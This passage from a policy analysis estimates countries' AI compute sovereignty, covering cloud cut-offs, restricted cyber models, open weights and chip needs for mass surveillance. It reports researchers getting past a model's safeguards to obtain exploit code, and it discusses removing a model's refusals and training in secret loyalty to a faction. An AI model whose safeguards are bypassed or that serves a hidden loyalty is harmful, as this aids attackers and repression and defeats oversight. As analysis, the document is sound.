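| Harbor | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Valley | 30,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Capital | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Lorania** | **100,000** | **10,000 (10%)** | **13,000 (13%)** | **49,000 (49%)** |
| Lorania, if the telephone company runs Valley on licensed American software | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 25,000 (25%) | 49,000 (49%) |
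| Lorania, if Valley can run disconnected | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 40,000 (40%) | 52,000 (52%) |

In the row with licensed software, all of Valley works on the first day, but half is out of use after a month because licences have begun to lapse. The disconnected version loses only a fifth of its capacity over the year, to broken parts and outdated software. The design of the cloud matters most in the first weeks. After a year the three results are nearly the same, because Lorania's engineers have had time to replace the American software. With less skilled engineers, the gap would stay wide. The totals also depend heavily on Harbor. If the state could not legally or practically seize it, they would be 31%, 31% and 34% after a year.

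The choice of denominator also matters. Before the cut-off, Loranians used only 45,000 H100e and foreign firms used the rest. Under either alternative design, the 40,000 H100e that remain after the first day would cover 89% of Loranians' previous use if Loranians took over the machines that foreigners had rented. Under the original arrangement, the figure is 22%. A country that hosts many foreign customers can therefore lose most of its compute while its own users lose relatively little.

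If China ordered the cut-off instead, only Capital would be affected, and only gradually, as its Huawei parts wore out. Lorania would score 100% on the first day and perhaps 99% after a year.

Governments could collect most of the inputs. Contracts show when licences lapse, operators know who has administrator rights, and a warehouse inventory shows how long spare parts would last. A government could also disconnect a site from its provider for a day and see what stops. A month-long drill would cost much more, and the one-year figure will always be an estimate.

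Published studies measure something simpler than what fraction of a ministry's computers would still work a month after a foreign cloud provider cut it off. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, rated 16 of 28 European countries as at high risk of an American cut-off of their defence clouds and seven more as at medium risk, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems*. The institute searched procurement notices and defence websites for terms such as "cloud", "Microsoft" and "Oracle". These searches can identify suppliers, but they can't show how much would still work without them.

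### When a foreign veto restrains a government

A high score on the continued-operation test is not always good for a country's citizens. If a leader wants to use AI for mass surveillance, a foreign provider's ability to stop the service may be one of the few restraints left. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism.

Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit was a real but weak restraint of this kind. Microsoft learned of the surveillance from journalists, because its privacy commitments kept it from looking at the customer's files. Its investigators then worked from business records, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. If the ministry had run the same software disconnected on its own premises, Microsoft might not have had even those records, or any quick way to turn the service off. A ministry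 that can move its data to another cloud also keeps the capability after a delay. And a foreign company or government can use the same power to cut off service for its own purposes, as critics of the sanctions on the ICC prosecutor would point out.

In Lorania, if Valley could run disconnected, 40,000 H100e of compute would survive the first day of an American cut-off instead of 10,000. The president could also keep using more compute over American objections, provided that the telephone company obeys. If the company's managers and engineers can refuse the president's orders, the country still gains protection against a cut-off, but the president does not gain control of all that compute.

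## Domestic developers, foreign models and open weights

If the United States cut Lorania off, Lorania would keep the 10,000 H100e at its Capital site but would also need a model to run on them. A country can get a capable model from a developer at home, from a foreign company that sells access to its own servers, or by downloading published weights. A government can give orders to a domestic developer. A foreign service usually offers a better model, but the company or its government can withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already copied, though open models tend to be some months behind the best and the country has to supply the chips.

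### Deciding whether a country has a frontier developer

Organisations in many countries train AI models, so a count of frontier developers needs a threshold. A workable rule is to count a country as having a frontier developer if an organisation whose ultimate parent is headquartered there has trained, from scratch, a model at most 12 months behind the world's best. The 12-month cutoff is arbitrary, and the count also depends on which score is used to compare models.

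Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 and China's DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145; both were released in December 2025. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so China would have failed the 12-month rule when the gap was widest.

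Other scores make the two countries look closer. On Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) gives this as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no meaningful zero. If Arena points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Such votes are a weak test of long or difficult tasks because people can't easily judge the answers.

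A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it can mean two things. One is the age of the American model that today's best Chinese model has just matched. The other is the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, which is what scaling01 cares about in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For today's best American model, that time is still unknown. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Ahmed warns that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months.

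Public scores also exclude models that developers don't release. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap between Chinese and American models may be widening for this reason, since Chinese labs publish many of their best systems and American labs do not.

Training compute offers a rough check. Poleg (*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*) adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. When a model has developers in several countries, he splits it equally among those countries. This is reasonable for a world total, but it could credit a country with half of a model it doesn't control.

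A developer's headquarters is a better guide to who controls a model than the place where it was trained. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, for new training data centers, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. If Anthropic trained Claude in Australia, the Australian government could close the site, but an American company would still hold the weights. Chinese developers may already train abroad. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were used, which those labs can only rent or smuggle. A model trained in Johor is still Chinese if the weights go back to a Chinese company. Headquarters can also mislead, so the rule is based on the ultimate parent company. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but owned by Google.

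| Country | Main developers | Lag behind the best model | Training compute | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | None | Most of the world's | Frontier |
| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu | 6 to 7 months | Most of the rest | Frontier with a 12-month limit, borderline with a 6-month one |
| France | Mistral AI | Uncertain | Part of a very small remainder | Domestic developer, provisionally not frontier |
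| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute | Uncertain | Part of a very small remainder | Domestic developer, provisionally not frontier |

The French and Emirati codes are provisional because they are based on training compute, and a developer can build a strong model with little of it. France would move up if its measured lag were under a year. The Emirati case shows why the rule requires training from scratch. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon models itself. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025, is a version of an Alibaba model that was trained further, so counting it would credit the UAE with abilities that came largely from China.

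### Who got the restricted models of 2026

Most countries rely on foreign services, which sell ordinary models to almost any paying customer. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, and customers can also buy it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But in 2026 the leading American developers began withholding their strongest cyber capabilities from the public. The order in which they gave outsiders access to these capabilities directly measures access at the frontier, and a country's place in that order can differ greatly from its rank by share of chips.

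In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners listed in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* are all American and include Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. The US National Security Agency also had access. Security Management described the early recipients as 40 organisations in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants could use the model for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic, about three times the current price of Fable 5.2.

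Anthropic chose the recipients, but the US government soon had influence over the choice. In late April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand access to 120 organisations. The official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic had too little compute to serve more customers without slowing the service for federal agencies. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners that included the US government. The White House had presumably dropped its objection by then.

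India shows how a country's position can change within months. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic asking it to include some. The June expansion, about eight weeks after the launch, included India. In November the Jaipur company Data Ingenious announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, 12 days after the model's release. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic now sorts verified organisations into tiers that determine which security uses they may pursue, and Data Ingenious has not disclosed its tier. Coding India simply as "admitted" would therefore hide both the change over time and the uncertainty about which uses are permitted.

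OpenAI gave more users access from the start. The Next Web reports that the company offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less capable model than Mythos at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders. OpenAI also briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants faced the same vetting as commercial customers. The briefing doesn't establish that any of the allied governments had accounts or were using the model.

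OpenAI became more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it sold the model widely but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners. OpenAI planned to widen access later for defensive use through its Daybreak Blue programme.

| Restricted capability | Who got in | Known foreign access | Who decided |
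|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | Some British organisations | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, June | About 150 more | More than 15 countries, including India | Anthropic, after work with the US government |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Thousands of vetted defenders | Five Eyes governments briefed | OpenAI |
| Astra's full cyber capabilities, September | A handful of testers | No countries named | OpenAI |
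| Mythos 5.2, November | Verified organisations, in tiers | At least one Indian company | Anthropic |

A useful record for each country would include how long its first organisation waited for access, how many organisations got it, and whether anyone later revoked it. Revocation became important in June.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

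The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Some commentators describe the episode as America cutting off its allies, which is accurate about the order but not about who lost access.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's own tests, older models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7,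 so others could check the claim.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this followed Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refused harmless requests more often.

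| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Customers worldwide | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | US organisations, with talks on readmitting the wider group |

The suspension changed when Fable 5 was available but hardly changed which countries had access to it. It did create a difference between countries for Mythos 5, because the US government let American organisations back first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts their number at over 100. According to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost access 11 days after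 receiving it.

It is less clear how long the foreign exclusion lasted. HeadTopics reports that Australian security agencies were among those barred and that the government partly relaxed the order "after a couple of months". By Anthropic's dates, the exclusion lasted 18 days, and Harris and Cho give the same dates in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. HeadTopics may be counting from Mythos's first release in April, or the longer period may reflect how slowly foreign partners returned.

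*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that no earlier government action had caused a developer to withdraw a model from the public. If better identity checks let Anthropic verify nationality, it could obey a future order of the same kind by cutting off only foreigners. A country's access would then depend much more on its relations with Washington.

Developers can also delay access without being ordered to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had postponed wide access to Mythos by four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The delay was longer than India's wait to join Glasswing and applied to the public everywhere, including in the United States.

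### What open weights give a country

A government that fears such decisions can download a model. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, and in *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 models that other developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong argues that this open ecosystem helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips. If a country with few chips can get a nearly up-to-date model for free, the argument goes, chip counts are a misleading measure of its AI capability.

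Open models are fairly close behind the best closed ones. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. The best open models have mostly been Chinese, so Epoch AI's estimate conflicts with the estimate that Chinese models lag by six to seven months, presumably because the two differ in date or method. Individual releases can seem closer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the open model GLM-5.2 as matching Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, which a model carries out by itself. But that description reflected the enthusiasm of the model's first weekend, and Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Fable 5.

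Running one copy of a large open model takes little hardware, mainly enough fast memory to hold the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has one trillion parameters. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, and an eight-chip H200 server has 1,128.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100 servers needed | H200 servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 2 |
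| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 1 |

Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Brookings reports that Alibaba's techniques can halve memory use without loss of performance, and that Moonshot has trained a model to run at 4 bits from the start. At the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, roughly $17,700 per H100e, an eight-chip H100 server would cost about $140,000, which almost any ministry could afford.

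Serving a whole country takes far more than the single server that can support a small office. Corvino estimates that serving all of China takes about 431,000 installed H100e, which is roughly 3,000 for every ten million people. Open weights therefore make counts of chips for training less informative about what a country can do, and counts of chips for running models more informative. A country with 3,000 spare chips and no developer could use an open-weight model to run a national AI service that no foreign company could switch off, whereas without open weights it would have little to run on those chips.

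A country that downloads a model also needs engineers to install it, spread it across machines, repair faults and stop misuse. The model does not improve after release unless someone trains it further. If a country downloads a model that is four months behind the frontier and gets no successor for a year, it will then be 16 months behind. Its engineers can train the model on local data, but keeping up with the frontier would take the kind of compute the country was trying to do without.

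No developer has to release the weights of its next model, and the commercial case for doing so is weak. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says giving models away makes it very hard to earn money. Alibaba sold its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Luong gives a reason to expect more open releases, which is that wide adoption brings improvements that benefit the original developer. A country planning ten years ahead would be relying on a few Chinese companies continuing to find open release worthwhile, and on Beijing continuing to allow it.

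Open weights keep a state from monopolising a model within its country, but they do little to spread access if the state controls all the chips.

### Sixteen times the compute and a lead of six and a half months

China's position is harder to explain than that of a country that only downloads models. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, while the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. If compute determines capability, such a small lead needs an explanation.

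According to Live Trading News, the institute's explanation is that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of that lead. Distillation means prompting one model to produce outputs and training another model on them, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to a US Senate committee. She cited a report from Anthropic that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. China has rejected American accusations of aggressive and malicious distillation.

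Distillation saves compute because the American company's chips generate the training data. CNAS (2026) adds that distillation bypasses the security protecting a model's weights, since it requires only the model's outputs. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distill from that model.

The institute's numbers imply a simple conversion. If 16-fold compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then

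lead in months = 13 × log₂(R) / 4 = 3.25 × log₂(R),

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese training compute. A lead of 6.5 months corresponds to R = 4. Chinese models therefore perform as if their developers had a quarter of the American compute instead of a sixteenth, so whatever closes the gap is worth a fourfold increase in Chinese compute.

The result is sensitive to the assumed ratio of 16. If the true ratio were 8, the expected lead would be 9.75 months and only 3.25 months would need explaining. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates give the United States about seven times China's total stock of AI compute, though they include chips used to run models and exclude chips China rents abroad. The value of a doubling in months is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the frontier is moving.

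Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the difference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. It calls this "drafting" rather than distillation, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese labs also copy efficiency improvements that American labs have proven, buy the same specialised training tasks more cheaply, and may benefit from spies and loose talk. An Epoch AI essay describes how a small academic team, without using distillation, nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI still doubts that such spillovers are enough for followers with much less compute to keep up.

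For export policy, how much each source contributes to Chinese AI capabilities matters more than the total. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, separate "homegrown" capabilities from "US-derived" ones, which include those gained through smuggled chips or distillation. If Chinese progress is mostly US-derived, the American lead should widen when American developers block distillation or hold back their models. ChinaTalk likewise argues that if American labs kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

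The restricted models offer a partial test of whether Chinese labs struggle to copy models they can't query. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so a Chinese equivalent would have been due in late October if the lag were 6.5 months, or in May 2027 if it were 13. 80,000 Hours, writing no later than November, expected one "within months". Live Trading News reported that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. This fits the view that restricting access slows copying, but it is weak evidence, because K3 came out only three months after Mythos and would have fallen short at either lag. A Chinese lab could also have an unpublished equivalent.

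If American labs blocked distillation and the November rule reduced the chips that Chinese labs can rent, those who think compute counts mislead would be right if the Chinese lag stayed near six months through 2027, and those who trust the counts would be right if it moved toward 13 months. A lag of nine months, which Ahmed mentions, would be hard to interpret because both restrictions are tightening at once. Comparing the lag across skills would help separate their effects. If China fell behind mainly in cyber work, where it can't use the best American models, lost distillation would be the more likely cause. If it fell equally far behind in ordinary coding, for which anyone who can open an account can still query Fable 5.2, the chip shortage would be the better explanation.

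## Training compute, inference compute and domestic coercion

Analysts usually compare the United States and China by their compute for training AI, because the country with more of it tends to have better models. An adequate model may be enough for a government that wants to watch, administer or coerce its own population, because most of its opponents are citizens without an AI cluster. The government would then need inference compute, the capacity to run that model on a whole country's data.

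### Why training needs one large cluster

Developers train a model through a long series of small corrections. For each one, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors and adjust its weights, starting from the result of the previous correction. Thousands of chips share the work of each correction and have to exchange results before the next can begin, so they need very fast links. A training run often lasts months, and at any point one broken chip can hold up all the others.

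During inference, a model can process one citizen's messages without using anyone else's, so an operator can spread the work across different cities, rent extra machines for a busy week, or wait until night, when chips are idle. Each copy of a large model needs closely linked memory, usually within one server or rack, but operators can split even a single request between servers. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, describe how the cloud company Cloudflare uses separate servers for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. The two stages can also run on different kinds of hardware.

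### 214,000 chips to train, 116 to read

The number of chips a job needs is

chips = total FLOP / (seconds available × useful FLOP per second per chip).

H100s seldom get near their peak speed, so assume 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 15% of the 8-bit peak. For training, take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026. Over 90 days, the run needs

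5 × 10²⁶ / (90 × 86,400 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 214,000 H100s.

During inference, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses on that token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters, but only about 32 billion are active. A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

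Suppose a government feeds such a model 5,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million people. That is about 3,700 words per person, or a transcript of 25 minutes of talk. It needs

10,000,000 × 5,000 × 6 × 10¹⁰ / (86,400 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 116 H100s.

The training run needs about 1,850 times as many chips. The 116 chips would fit in 15 servers costing roughly $2 million at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case. That is far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the US rule on remote access starts to apply. Reading the same amount for all 1.4 billion people in China would take about 16,000 H100s, less than 1% of the chips that Epoch AI's figures imply the country has.

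Newer hardware could probably do the job with less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s can run Kimi K2.6. After fitting the model to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimates that one rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that ratio, the rack also processes 3.2 million input tokens a second. Processing everyone's messages in the example means handling about 580,000 input tokens a second on average, which would take less than a fifth of one rack.

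The training figure, by contrast, is too low for a country that wants to make its own frontier model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), final training runs make up a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute, so counting experiments would at least double the total. A country also can't easily compensate for a small cluster by training for longer. The run would take more than five years on 10,000 H100s, while Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

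### Larger models, video and paperwork

The figure of 116 depends on what the government wants the model to do. These are some variations for the same country of 10 million, with all inputs assumed:

| Task | Assumptions | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Read everyone's messages | 5,000 tokens a person a day, 30 billion active parameters | 116 |
| Read them with a larger model | 300 billion active parameters | 1,160 |
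| Process everyone's official paperwork | 50,000 tokens a person a year, 30 billion active parameters | 3 |
| Match faces on a million cameras | One frame a second, small specialised network at 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a frame | 170 |
| Interpret everything on a million cameras | One frame a second, 250 tokens a frame, 30 billion active parameters | 50,000 |

Having a general model interpret every frame of video takes over 400 times as much compute as having it read everyone's messages. Sampling one frame a minute instead of one a second would reduce this to about 830 H100s. A government would more likely run the small face-matching network on every camera and use the general model only on selected clips. If it selected 1% of the footage, the general model would need 500 H100s.

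Checking every tax return, benefit claim and permit for signs of disloyalty would take almost no compute. A state that tried this would struggle to gather the records in one place long before it ran short of chips.

### Agents fill memory

An agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, puts a different kind of load on hardware. Each step draws on the agent's whole history, and operators avoid repeating most of that work by storing intermediate results in a cache. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Cached tokens need much less calculation, but they take up fast memory.

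Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6 needs a cache of about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, an agent with a history of 262,000 tokens needs 9.2 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the caches of eight or nine agents, ignoring the space the model itself needs.

| Use of agents in a country of 10 million | Agents running at once | H100s for the caches alone |
|---|---|---|
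| Investigate 1% of the population each day, for an hour each | 4,200 | 480 |
| Supply the working hours of 200,000 officials | 48,000 | 5,500 |
| Assign a permanent agent to every person | 10 million | 1.15 million |

Running permanent agents for everyone would take more than five times as many chips as the training run. Few countries could afford that many, but many could obtain the 5,500 in the middle row. That row is also relevant to the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could free a leader from needing officials' cooperation. Agents can run 168 hours a week, so 48,000 of them cover the desk hours of 200,000 people. This calculation compares only hours, and the argument depends much more on whether agents could do the officials' jobs than on the number of chips.

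The number of agents that a given stock of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips that memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 will allow. Their estimate is about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model. With the most capable models, they estimate enough agents to supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, or about 33 to 167 million agents. Running one agent for each of 10 million people would therefore use about 0.5% of that hardware with the cheap model and 6% to 30% with the most capable ones.

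### Why peak operations mislead

H100e is based on peak operations per second, which is a fair guide to how fast chips can process input tokens but a poor guide to how fast they can generate output tokens or how many agents they can serve.

Chips process a model's input all at once, and their calculation speed limits how fast they can do it. They generate output one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's weights from memory. In Epoch AI's example, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a 72-chip rack takes about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch them. One fetch can serve many users, so operators try to process as many users' requests as possible together. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack needs about 870 simultaneous users before calculation becomes the bottleneck. With fewer users, some of the rack's peak computing capacity goes unused.

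The mismatch is larger for agents. If 10 million agents each write 35 tokens a second, the rule of two operations per active parameter for each token gives an estimate of 70,000 H100s, a sixteenth of the number needed to hold their caches. The rule also omits the computation needed to attend to earlier tokens, which is small for a text message but considerable for an agent with a long history.

The same chips generate fewer tokens per second when inputs are longer. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process each input from scratch. Caching avoids much of that calculation but requires more memory and more traffic between machines.

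Links between chips matter because a cache is useful only on the machine that runs the next step of a task. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, operators have to move caches quickly between machines or send each conversation back to the machine that holds its cache. They also have to move some of the data to slower memory when the fast memory is full. A government with thousands of chips in scattered offices could use them to read messages well, but it would run agents less efficiently than a commercial data center with the same chips.

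Agent tasks vary so much in their balance of calculation and memory that no single number can rank chips for all of them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for more varied hardware on these grounds. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but has plenty of memory bandwidth. Reading the messages of 10 million people would take about 770 H20s instead of 116 H100s, but for running agents, an H20 is worth much more than 0.15 of an H100.

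### Epoch AI's inference index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to account for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, then combined the index with chip sales for the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which produced Epoch AI's finding that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian trade-press report, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. It also reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, made up about 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of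 peak operations.

The index could change how countries compare. By its estimate, one GB300 does the agent work of eight H200s, although it counts as only about 2.5 H100e. A country with 100,000 H200s would therefore lead one with 30,000 GB300s by 100,000 to 75,000 in H100e, but trail it by 2.4 to 1 in agent capacity. The effect on China is harder to predict. The index would probably count China's H20s for more, but it also gives more weight to low-precision calculation, and Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips, unlike the newer Ascend 950, can't calculate in 4 bits.

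These figures are modelled. In the one real test in the Russian report, Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, and a GB300 reached about half the predicted rate. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate stays the same. If only the newest Nvidia chips do, growth is slower, because the B300 and GB300 supplied about 47% of agent capacity in mid-2026. Halving their contribution, and assuming almost none were in use a year earlier, would reduce the growth from 4.6-fold to about 3.5-fold, which is still faster than the growth in peak operations.

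Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, compared with the eightfold improvement from the H200 to the GB300.

Analysts could instead use measurements from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of power. An analyst who knows a data center's power supply and chip type could use this result to estimate how many agents the data center can run. But coding agents may be a poor stand-in for agents that compare phone records or draft arrest warrants.

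### When training compute matters more

Whoever trains a model has the most say over how it behaves. A commercial model may refuse to draw up lists of dissidents, but a faction that trains its own model can leave out such refusals. The faction can also train the model to be secretly loyal to it, a danger *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

But changing a model's behaviour takes far less compute than creating the model. Training uses roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training a downloaded model with 30 billion active parameters on another 100 million tokens requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do this in around 17 hours, although holding and updating a large model's weights would take several more chips. A security service that objects to a model's refusals can therefore probably remove them without a training cluster. Hidden loyalties are more of a problem for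 a government that downloads somebody else's model, because it may not find the ones the original developer put there.

A better argument for training compute is that the newest capabilities could decide a contest for power. A faction might need only a brief lead if it could break into the army's communications and the army had no comparable AI to defend them. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest cyber capabilities in 2026 because they took such advantages seriously. If a lead of a few months is enough, controlling the training cluster matters more than controlling any number of chips that run last year's model.

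Evidence from November 2026 weakens that argument for at least one task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A security service could use the same method against journalists' computers without training a model. The test doesn't cover hardened military networks, where the gap between an open model and the best closed one may matter more.

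Large training clusters can also be used for inference. The 214,000 H100s in the example could process the daily messages of more than 18 billion people, so whoever controls them has ample compute for surveillance. Scattered inference chips can't be used as a large training cluster.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total compute in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second) and its number of frontier models in each generation. They compare this to air power, where a few modern fighters can beat many old ones. The comparison works between states that both have AI power, but not between a state and a population under surveillance that has none. The 116 H100s deliver about 0.00003 useful zettaFLOPS, too little to show up in any rounded national total.

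The useful measure for mass surveillance and routine administration is whether someone can direct a few hundred or a few thousand chips and run an adequate model on them. Almost any state can, so ranking countries by compute is of little use in assessing this risk. It matters more which agency holds the chips and who could stop that agency. Replacing officials with AI agents takes enough hardware that inference-weighted capacity becomes an informative measure. Training compute, or access to the newest restricted models, is the better measure when the opponent also has advanced AI, such as a rival security service, an army that stays loyal to the constitution, or a foreign state.

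### Data, officials and enforcement

Real surveillance systems suggest that governments often have enough chips for surveillance. The Israeli military unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud could build its archive only because it could intercept the calls. Storing 25 minutes of calls a day for 10 million people at 16 kilobits a second would take about 11,000 terabytes a year, and an archive of that size may be easier for outsiders to notice than 15 servers.

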